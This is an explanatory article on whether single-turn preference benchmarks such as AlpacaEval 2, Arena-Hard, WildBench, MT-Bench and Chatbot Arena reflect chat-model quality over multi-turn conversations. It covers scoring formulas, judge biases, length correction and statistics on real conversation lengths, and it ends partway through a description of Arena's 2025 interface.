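# How well single-turn preference benchmarks assess multi-turn conversation in chat models

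## Turns, preferences and what it means for a score to carry over

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers a person's messages in an ongoing exchange. Many requests have no single correct answer. For example, two travel posts about Hawaii can both be fine even though one is clearly better. In a preference benchmark, a person or another language model therefore reads two models' replies to the same message and picks the better one. The organisers use many of these choices to rank the models.

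Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing models this way in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They argued that benchmarks with short correct answers could not really distinguish a chat model from the base language model it was built on, even though people strongly preferred the chat model.

Most preference comparisons cover one or two exchanges between user and model. Many real conversations are longer and can go wrong in ways that can't be seen in any single reply. Judging how far a score from short comparisons holds later in a conversation requires both evidence and a definition of "holds".

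### A conversation that goes wrong in its third turn

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. Suppose a user asks for three weeknight dinners and says that nothing may contain nuts, because their daughter is allergic. The model suggests a creamy chicken curry, tacos and a lentil soup, all safe. In the second turn, the user asks for a shopping list and the model writes a tidy one. In the third, the user asks for a dessert that uses up the leftover cream, and the model suggests panna cotta with a toasted almond crumble, giving exact quantities and a useful tip about setting time.

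That last reply is the worst in the conversation because it conflicts with the allergy mentioned in turn one. Read alone, though, it is very good. A judge who saw only the message about the cream would have no reason to mark it down, and might well prefer it to a plainer panna cotta from a model that had remembered the allergy.

A *single-turn* test evaluates the reply to an opening message, while a *multi-turn* test evaluates a reply that follows at least one earlier turn. Only a multi-turn test can catch an error that depends on an earlier turn, as in the almond example, and only if the judge reads the earlier turns and takes them into account.

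### From judgements to a ranking

The judge is often an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade a reply or choose between two. Zheng and colleagues call the first method single-answer grading and the second pairwise comparison, in which the judge can also declare a tie. LLM judges tend to favour whichever reply comes first. When the researchers gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the same reply won both times, treating inconsistent verdicts as ties.

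A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, usually counting each tie as half a win. Fifty wins, twenty ties and thirty losses make a win rate of 60%. That is a much better result against the best model in the world than against a weak one. Win rates can be compared directly if every model has faced the same opponent. If models have faced different opponents, the organisers need a way to put all the results on one scale.

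The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chat model a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. A fitting program searches for the set of strengths under which the observed votes are most likely. Leaderboards often convert the result to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

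P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model at 1300 points should win about 64 of every 100 comparisons against a model at 1200. The gap of 100, divided by 400, is 0.25; ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56; and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. (On the first formula's scale the gap is 0.58, which gives the same answer.) A lead of 20 points gives about 53 wins in 100, a difference few individual users would notice.

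These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score changes no prediction. If every model got worse by the same amount by the tenth turn, a Bradley-Terry table from tenth-turn votes would therefore look just like one from first-turn votes.

To compare two rankings, researchers use a *rank correlation*, a number that runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a single-turn benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and a multi-turn benchmark ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's version of the coefficient takes the number of places each model has moved, d, and computes

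ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here four models have moved by one place and C has not moved, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and with n = 5 the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs of models instead. Two of the ten pairs have changed order and eight have not, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same two rankings give 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the coefficient, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

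Five models is also a very small sample. Of the 120 ways to order them, eight give a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ordering would score that high about one time in fifteen. The coefficient also treats a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom, although someone who wants the best model cares mostly about the top.

### What people want from several turns

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*, note that researchers often combine naturalness, task completion and user satisfaction into one notion, "human preference". This notion is convenient for a benchmark, but it covers abilities that a model can have or lack separately.

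In the dessert example, the model failed to keep to an earlier instruction. Keeping to instructions is harder than it sounds because, as the survey notes, users may add a constraint, broaden or revise a request, or expect one tone or role throughout. A model should follow "no nuts" for the whole conversation but drop "dinner for four" once the user writes that ten people are coming. Both the model and the judge have to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

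Remembering facts is closely related, except that the user may never have phrased the fact as an instruction. Consistency concerns the model's own statements. If it recommended one oven temperature in turn two and a different one in turn five, it should explain the change. The model should also ask questions when a request is unclear. One test in the survey is a game of twenty questions, in which the model must identify something by asking about it. Recovery from errors means that when a user points out a mistake, the model fixes it and leaves the rest alone. Finally, nobody can assess whether the user reached their goal until the conversation is over, since every reply can be pleasant and competent and the user can still leave without a meal plan.

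Some of these abilities may even make a model lose votes in a short comparison. A clarifying question doesn't yet answer the user's request, so a judge who sees only that turn could easily prefer a rival model that guessed what the user meant, even though it only becomes clear in the next turn whether the guess was right.

### Order, level and faults

A single-turn result can carry over to multi-turn conversation in three senses.

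A single-turn score can carry over to later turns in three senses. First, the models that rank high on opening messages may also rank high later on. Second, a model may perform about as well later on as its single-turn score predicts. Third, the single-turn test may reveal the errors that people will meet in longer conversations.

A benchmark can predict the order of models, their level of performance or their faults in later turns without predicting the other two. If three models satisfy 95%, 90% and 85% of users' requests in the first turn, and 70%, 62% and 55% in the sixth, the order has carried over but the level has not. If two models start at 80% and 70% and trade places by turn six, the average stays at 75%, but anyone who chose by the first-turn ranking has the wrong model. A benchmark could also predict both order and level correctly without showing that the typical failure in turn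 six is forgetting a user's allergy, so a developer who wanted to repair the model would learn very little from it.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models on requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn preference benchmark, presenting each request once as an opening message and once after related exchanges, at the end of a conversation of up to eight turns. An LLM judge compared each model's replies in both settings with a fixed set of single-turn replies from an older GPT-4 model. For the ten models in the main comparison, the win rates in the two settings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks, and the models in each pair were within two percentage points of each other in both settings.

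Win rates carried over less well. Eight of the ten models had lower win rates in the multi-turn setting, though the largest drop, for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, was only 7.7 points. Graf and colleagues then compared each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request sent as an opening message. If a model handled both equally well, its multi-turn replies should win about half the time, but for nine of the ten models they won less than half. GPT-5 Chat came first in both ordinary rankings and Llama 3.1 8B came last in both, yet each model's multi-turn replies beat its single-turn replies only 40.2% of the time. A model's rank was therefore almost no guide to how much worse it got in multi-turn conversation.

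The test deliberately leaves out almost all of the third sense. Every user message is self-contained, because otherwise the single-turn version would lack information. A model that ignored everything before the final message could therefore still write a good final reply, and the test would not catch a mistake like the almond crumble.

### Whose earlier replies the model sees

Multi-turn tests differ in who wrote the earlier replies. With *supplied history*, the tested model receives a conversation whose earlier replies it did not write. With *own history*, it wrote those replies, and any mistakes it made remain in the conversation.

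Graf and colleagues use supplied history, meaning that the same GPT-4 model that provides the comparison answers also writes the replies in the middle of each conversation. Every tested model therefore gets the same conversation, and a difference in the final reply can't come from one model having had easier earlier turns. When they had a weaker model write the middle replies, the scores changed but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same.

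The drawback of supplied history is that it doesn't show how a model's errors affect its later replies. Suppose a model in the dinner conversation put ground almonds on the shopping list in turn two. Under own history, the almonds would be in its context for turn three, and it might well suggest a dessert that uses them. Under supplied history, a competent reply replaces the bad one, so the mistake can't lead to others. Good supplied replies may also help a weak model, which can copy their format and level of detail.

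Having each model continue from its own earlier replies is closer to real use, and it is how the public voting site Chatbot Arena works when people chat with two anonymous models side by side. It also makes the models harder to compare, because after a few turns their conversations may differ so much that the next user message suits one and makes no sense in the other. Low scores are also harder to interpret, since a bad fifth reply may reflect a weakness in handling long conversations or just one early mistake.

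### How long real conversations are

Whether single-turn scores carry over would matter little if nearly all conversations ended after one turn. Published counts of turns per conversation differ widely, partly because researchers define a turn differently. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) defines a turn as one message from one speaker, so its minimum of seven turns is only three or four user messages. In the next few paragraphs, a turn is one user message plus one reply.

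The two conversation logs that researchers have used most contain mainly short exchanges. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 1.61 turns for WildChat and 2.02 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The median is 1 for both, so at least half of the conversations in each stopped after the first reply. The paper's own collection, made up of conversations that users of five commercial chatbots chose to share publicly, has a mean of 4.62 and a median of 2. People presumably share the conversations they find interesting, which probably raises its turn counts.

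WildChat's conversations are probably shorter than typical chatbot conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the dataset with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that much of WildChat looks automated, with identical templates for tasks such as translation. The paper's sample of everyday Copilot use in 2024 has 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, or about 2.3 turns each. The number of user messages per conversation grew roughly one and a half times over the six months of the study.

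The longest average conversation length for ordinary use comes from complete ChatGPT histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, with a standard deviation of 17.8, so a minority must have been very long. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the average describes regular users. But heavy use alone does not explain the length, since WildChat users who met the same threshold averaged only 2.6 turns.

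Each conversation has exactly one first reply, so the mean also determines what share of all replies come later. The last column of the table gives this share.

| Conversations | Source | Mean turns | Median turns | Replies with at least one earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Yan and colleagues | 1.6 | 1 | 38% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yan and colleagues | 2.0 | 1 | 50% |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Hicke and Tomlinson | 2.3 | – | 56% |
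| ShareChat | Yan and colleagues | 4.6 | 2 | 78% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Karnam and colleagues | 6.0 | – | 83% |

The median and the last column support different conclusions about how closely single-turn benchmarks match real use. Most conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have a single turn, which is what these benchmarks test. But about half of the replies in that dataset follow earlier turns, as do five in six replies to regular ChatGPT users.

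Conversations that continue past the first turn tend to last several turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) counts only replies that the user answered, which excludes all one-turn conversations. Its English-language samples average 3.3 such replies per conversation for WildChat and 6.9 for ShareChat, or about four and eight turns when the final, unanswered reply is included. Users' complaints and corrections also appear in the longer conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in which the user comments on the model's work average 5.5 turns, with the comment coming at turn 3.1 on average. These averages are partly a result of the fact that a user cannot comment on a reply before the second turn.

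Conversation length depends heavily on what people are doing. In Australian WildChat data, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found longer conversations for learning, advice and brainstorming than for tasks with a single output. Customer service conversations fall in the middle. In the live traffic that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes, about a quarter of conversations have one user message, the median is three messages and the 95th percentile is ten.

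Conversations with companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or fictional characters, are much longer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports a median of 32 turns and a mean of 64.3 for Character.AI, and a median of 30 and a mean of 564 for Replika, where a few very long transcripts account for most of the total. The sample is small (145 donated transcripts) and excludes very short ones. An older and broader set of Character.AI logs, *PIPPA* (2023), has a median of 10 turns, a mean of 40.41 and one conversation of 11,491 turns. Even if both sources count each message as a turn, so that every figure needs halving, the typical companion chat is several times as long as anything a one-turn or two-turn benchmark covers.

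## How the one-turn and two-turn benchmarks are built

Four automatic benchmarks became common for evaluating chat models in 2023 and 2024: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench. In each, the tested model replies to a fixed list of prompts and a version of GPT-4 judges the replies, so a developer can score a new model for about $20 or less without recruiting human voters. The benchmarks differ most in where their prompts come from and how much conversation comes before the judged reply.

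| Benchmark | Prompts | Where they come from | Earlier turns | Reference model | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Existing collections of instructions | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Users of Chatbot Arena | None | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Win rate |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Users in WildChat | Up to four, supplied history | Three models of different strength | Average reward per comparison |
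| MT-Bench | 80 pairs | Written by the researchers | None, then one (own history) | None | Mean of 160 grades |

The results below are mainly from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The results still show how the tests work and what can raise or lower a score.

### AlpacaEval 2 and its length correction

AlpacaEval 2 sends each of its 805 instructions as an opening message. Its makers chose them to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford, and many are easy. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 20 of them ask for recipes, while only 6% are coding tasks and 3% are mathematics. One just asks for the capital of Australia, which gives a judge very little basis for comparing two competent models.

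In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference replies and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it compares the tested model's reply with the reference reply, shown in random order. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the program scores each comparison using the probabilities GPT-4 Turbo assigns to the two possible verdicts, rather than recording only a winner, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 and a clear one as 0.95. The raw win rate is the average of these 805 scores, as a percentage.

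This win rate depends heavily on length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the reference model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary replies rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, human annotators also favored longer replies, choosing them 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 68% for the original GPT-4 judge. Longer replies may often be better, so not all of this preference is a mistake, but a developer could exploit it by making a model wordier.

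Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. They used a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up several influences and turns the sum into a probability. For tested model m, reference model b and instruction x, it is

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the tested reply's length minus the reference reply's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so a reply gains less and less from each extra paragraph. In the third, γ_x stands for the difficulty of the instruction, and the factor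 in front of it allows one model to cope better with difficult instructions than the other.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Fit one regression to the judge's preferences for all the models on the leaderboard together, to estimate the difficulty γ_x of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other terms for each model separately. This way, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change anyone else's score.
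3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability of a win on each instruction.
4. Average the 805 probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a strength term of −0.4 and an instruction term of 0.1, and its reply is one standard deviation longer than the reference. If φ_m is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The three terms sum to 0.31, which gives a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance is 43%, so the model is favored to win on this instruction only because its reply is longer.

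The correction removed most of the effect. The reference model's score then varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for concise or detailed replies. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were little more than half as long as the reference model's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's replies to a few characters and leave only the best ones whole. The regression would then attribute the losses to the replies' short length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's replies, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m lowered it to 12.2%, still three times the uncorrected figure.

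The length correction has a drawback in multi-turn conversation that doesn't arise with opening messages. If a user writes "two sentences at most from now on" in turn one, a long reply in turn four is wrong, but a formula that treats length as a matter of style would discount part of that error.

The official AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard is out of date. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, dates its last update to 27 December 2024, so it contains no models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest length-controlled score, 86.46%, belongs to NullModel, an entry designed to show that people could game the benchmark. Graf and colleagues still used the benchmark's prompts for their multi-turn comparison in 2026.

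### Arena-Hard

Easy prompts make it hard to tell good models apart, so Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, looked for a way to find difficult ones automatically. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and all multi-turn conversations. A program grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, including specificity, complexity and need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

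This filter selects for specificity as well as difficulty, because a prompt earns the specificity point only if it leaves no ambiguity about what the user wants. Vague requests, where a good model would ask a clarifying question and the user would answer it in the next turn, are therefore less likely to be included. The resulting tasks are also mostly about programming, with Lin and colleagues classing over 57% as coding or debugging.

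The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's reply with the reference reply on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these judgements into a win rate against the reference, and a strong preference for the reference reply lowers a model's win rate more than a slight one.

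Li and colleagues also extended the length correction to formatting. Their method, style control, adds terms for reply length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its ordinary score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7 to 39.8.

The Arena-Hard paper acknowledges that the benchmark does not test multi-turn conversation, and gives the shortage of multi-turn data in crowdsourced collections as a reason. But the first step in building the benchmark was to discard the multi-turn conversations that were available.

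Arena-Hard has stayed in use longer than AlpacaEval 2. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a second version with 500 new difficult prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts and newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, last updated its data page, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, in May 2025. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, which collects published results, has entries from September 2025 and January 2026. Scores from the two versions of Arena-Hard are not comparable, because both the prompts and the judges changed.

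### WildBench

WildBench is the only one of these benchmarks that uses real conversations with their earlier turns. Lin and colleagues took its 1,024 tasks from WildChat and kept up to four turns of history before the message that the tested model has to answer. That last message averages 979 characters and the whole prompt averages 3,402, so the history makes up about 70% of the text. Many tasks have no history, though, and Lin and colleagues report only that over 20% of the conversations have several turns.

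Before choosing the tasks, they removed conversations of more than five turns, reasoning that longer ones tend to cover several topics. This makes each task easier to judge, but topic changes are part of what makes long conversations hard. For example, a user who mentions an allergy while planning dinner and then asks for help with a work email still expects the model to remember the allergy when the conversation returns to dessert.

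The replies in the conversation history came from the ChatGPT models that WildChat's users were talking to, not from the tested model. The tested model has to take this history into account, and the judge sees it too.

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions to help the judge. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them. The checklist for a poetic essay about the G20 summit includes whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and mentions ancient Indian history, as the user had asked. In a multi-turn task, a checklist could remind the judge of a nut allergy it might otherwise overlook, but only if the models or the reviewers included the allergy.

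WildBench has two scores. The pairwise score, WB-Reward, uses a judge to compare the tested model's replies with those of three baselines: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. A reply earns 1 point if it is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The final score is the average over all tasks and all three baselines. Using several baselines helps distinguish between weak models, which would lose nearly every comparison with a single very strong model.

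For the other metric, WB-Score, the judge grades each reply on its own from 1 to 10. The program then subtracts 5 and doubles the result, so an 8 becomes 6 and a 4 becomes −2. Scoring a model this way costs about $5, a third or a quarter of the price of the pairwise version.

Lin and colleagues deal with length more simply than Dubois and colleagues do. They count a slight win as a tie if the winning reply is longer by more than a chosen number of characters. They recommend a limit of 500 characters, although it made very little difference to how well WB-Reward matched human votes.

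Both scores average over all the tasks, so each combines a model's results on opening messages with its results on later turns. The second version of WildBench dates from May 2024, and its published ranking covers 40 models from that time. Researchers still cite the benchmark in 2026, but the ranking is now of historical interest.

### MT-Bench and its second turn

MT-Bench, from 2023, was the first of the four benchmarks and is the only one in which every item has a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question's follow-up is fixed, regardless of the model's first reply.

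One writing question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. The follow-up asks the model to rewrite its post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The model needs its first reply to do this, and because each model writes its own first reply, each has a different text to rewrite.

A mathematics question shows how the first turn can help or hurt a model in the second. The first turn asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the second asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that answered the first question correctly has already found the only real solution, while one that miscalculated has a wrong value in its history.

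GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the MT-Bench score is the plain average of the 160 grades. Although the benchmark is meant to test multi-turn conversation, half of the score therefore comes from replies to opening messages. The average can also hide a large difference between the turns. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, gives separate scores for each turn. Two versions of the model WizardLM scored almost the same in the first turn, 7.13 for the larger and 7.12 for the smaller, but in the second turn the larger scored 6.89 and the smaller 5.59.

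Thirteen of the 14 models in that comparison scored lower in the second turn, and only GPT-4 improved, from 8.96 to 9.03. The models' rankings in the two turns were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, although the smaller WizardLM fell from sixth place to ninth. The size of the drop in scores is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately made the follow-ups challenging, so some of it may come from harder questions rather than from their being asked second.

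**Why the judge sees both conversations.** For pairwise comparison, Zheng and colleagues first gave the judge each turn in a separate prompt, but this went wrong when a follow-up referred to an earlier reply. In one case, the user asked for five ideas for turning famous paintings into children's activities, then for a concrete plan for the second idea. Model A's second idea was about Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and model B's was about the *Mona Lisa*. Each model wrote a plan for its own second idea. GPT-4, the judge, looked up the second idea in B's list, concluded that A had planned the wrong painting, and declared B the winner.

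The researchers then put both complete conversations into one prompt, one after the other, and told the judge to focus on the second question. This greatly reduced such mix-ups, but the judge has to keep track of twice as much text as either model did, and the amount grows with every added turn.

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare replies from six models. They then measured how often two judges, human or GPT-4, picked the same winner. The GPT-4 agreement figures are for pairwise comparison.

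| Agreement on MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, without ties | 85% | 85% |
| Two people, without ties | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, with ties | 66% | 66% |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 67% |

GPT-4 agreed with people as often in the second turn as in the first, and about as often as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that an LLM judge can handle one follow-up. But the 85% agreement rate overstates the judge's reliability because it leaves out ties, including verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. This excludes about a third of the comparisons, presumably the difficult ones. The six models also ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained for chat, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement was about 70% for the most closely matched pairs.

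The one difference between turns in the human votes was that people preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often in the second. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a multi-turn test better reveals some advanced abilities. If one follow-up is enough to change win rates, a model's first-turn win rate doesn't reliably predict even its second-turn win rate.

MT-Bench can no longer separate the best models. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models now score above 9, so a model that handles follow-ups much better than its rivals can gain only a fraction of a point.

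### Position and length bias in the judges

GPT-4 tends to favour the first reply, especially when the two replies are close in quality. When Zheng and colleagues had it compare GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the replies was swapped. For GPT-3.5 and Claude, which were close in quality, only 67.5% did. The bias also varies by subject. For pairs of very similar answers, 86% of verdicts on mathematics and coding stayed the same, but only 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities did. Position bias is therefore worst for open-ended requests and closely matched models, where people most need a preference benchmark.

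The standard prompt tells the judge not to let the order or length of the replies influence it, but this hardly helps. With a shorter prompt that left out these instructions, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65% to 62.5%. The benchmarks therefore rely on their procedures to deal with order bias. Arena-Hard uses both orders, while AlpacaEval picks one at random, so the bias roughly cancels out over 805 instructions, though it may still decide individual verdicts. MT-Bench's usual score avoids the problem because the judge grades one model at a time.

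To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in only 8.7%, so it could evidently spot plain repetition. Its successor's preference for detailed replies in AlpacaEval 2 was harder to deal with, because extra detail often adds new information.

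Judges can also get facts wrong. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Having it work out its own answer first reduced the errors to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3.

The tests of position bias used only first-turn questions, and the mathematics test covered very few problems. They give little idea of how these biases develop when a judge compares two ten-turn conversations.

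### What a high correlation with Chatbot Arena proves

The AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench papers all use Chatbot Arena to validate their benchmarks. They argue that a benchmark that ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's human voters is a cheap substitute for those voters. The table gives the Spearman correlations that three of the papers report.

| Benchmark | Dubois and colleagues: 38 models | Li and colleagues: 20 models, English votes | Lin and colleagues: 14 models, difficult English prompts |
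|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.94 | – | 0.96 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | – | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | – | – | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench | – | 0.90 | – |

All of these correlations are high, but they depend on the choice of models and votes. The length correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 in its makers' comparison, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.92 in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6%, applies when style control is applied to both the benchmark and the Arena votes, and the votes come only from difficult English prompts.

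A wide range of models also makes a high correlation easier to get. For the 20 models with both scores in LMSYS's 2023 table, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, the correlation between MT-Bench and Arena works out at 0.97. It was 0.90 for the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues compared a year later. In that comparison, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

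A more basic problem for long conversations is that most Arena votes follow a single exchange, so the benchmarks and the human ranking largely measure the same short interaction. Zheng and colleagues likewise used 3,000 single-turn votes to compare LLM judges with Arena's voters. This kind of agreement is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people who judge a first reply, but it doesn't show whether those people would rank the models the same way after ten turns.

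The arithmetic of correlations makes the gap clear. If a benchmark has correlation r with Arena, and Arena has correlation q with a ranking from long conversations, then the benchmark's own correlation with the long-conversation ranking must lie within

r·q ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

If r is 0.98 and q is 0.7, the benchmark's correlation with the long-conversation ranking could be anything from 0.54 to 0.83. Raising r would narrow this range around 0.7, but it can't show whether q is really 0.7, 0.95 or 0.4. Measuring q requires testing models in long conversations.

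WildBench and Arena-Hard show how little conversation history affects validation against Arena. WildBench includes up to four earlier turns and Arena-Hard includes none, yet Lin and colleagues found that their correlations with Arena were 0.978 and 0.965. With 14 models, that gap amounts to three swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking. The correlations don't show whether the earlier turns made WildBench a better test of conversation. Even a larger gap would not have answered that question, because the benchmarks also differ in their subjects and reference models.

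Developers who choose benchmarks by their correlation with Arena could reject a good multi-turn benchmark. If a test accurately measured whether models remember a user's allergy after ten turns, and the models best at this were not the ones that write the most attractive first replies, the test's ranking would differ from Arena's and the correlation would be low.

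## How much conversation reaches the vote in open arenas

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, lets users write their own messages and decide when to vote, so some votes come after several turns. The number of these votes and what they measure depend on when users vote and what the site does with the conversation afterwards.

### One battle, from prompt to score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site runs each comparison, which it calls a battle. The user types any message, and the site sends it to two models and shows the replies side by side without naming the models. The user then picks the better reply, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad".

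A user who can't decide can send another message instead of voting. Both models receive it, and each continues from its own history, including its first reply. The site has no grading rubric, so one user may judge only the latest reply and another the whole conversation.

Arena shows the models' names after the user votes. According to its *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the user cast them while the models were anonymous. Users can also compare two models of their choice or chat with a single one, but votes on chosen pairs don't count, and single-model chats ordinarily have no vote (a later feature, Battles in Direct, adds some). The 2024 version of the site used keywords to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. Each extra turn adds a reply that could contain such a name, so this filter probably removed a larger share of long conversations than of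 short ones.

The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, with one correction. It learns more from close contests, so it shows evenly matched pairs more often, and without a correction those pairs would dominate the result. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. The fitting program looks for the scores that minimise

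Σ (1 / P(pair)) · (−log p)

where p is the probability that the scores gave to what the voter actually chose. If the scores give a model a 64% chance of winning and it wins, the vote adds 0.45 to the total before weighting. If it loses, the vote adds 1.02.

A model's rank also accounts for the uncertainty of its score. It is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. Several models can therefore share first place, and a model with few votes can rank high because nobody can yet show that others are better.

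The scoring formula doesn't include the number of turns, so a vote after the opening message counts as much as a vote after eight turns, and the overall score averages over whatever mix of lengths users produce. The first 243,329 conversations, up to January 2024, had a mean of 1.3 turns. Since every multi-turn conversation has at least one turn beyond the first, at most about 30% of these conversations were multi-turn, and the share was lower if some had more than two turns.

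The battles that continued past the first turn were probably not typical either. Chiang and colleagues present further chatting as the way to pick a winner when the first replies don't settle it. If people use it that way, multi-turn battles will include a disproportionate number of pairs whose first replies were about equally good.

### What the next pair of models inherits

In May 2025, the site launched a new interface that lets a user carry on with the same conversation after voting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains what happens next:

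1. The user votes and sees the names of the two models.
2. The site draws a new pair of anonymous models.
3. If the vote had a winner, both new models receive the winning reply as history. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the previous reply from its own side of the screen.
4. The user writes another message, compares the new replies and can vote again.

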